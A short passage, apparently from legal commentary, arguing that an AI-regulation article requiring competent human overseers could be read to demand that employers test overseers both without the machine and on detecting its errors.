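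Article 26 could be read more strictly. It requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so an employer whose overseers had completed a course but since lost their skill might no longer comply. But neither article explicitly requires employers to test people without the machine or to check whether they can find its errors. An employer who wanted to know whether its overseers were still competent would have to do both, because a person can pass one test and fail the other.
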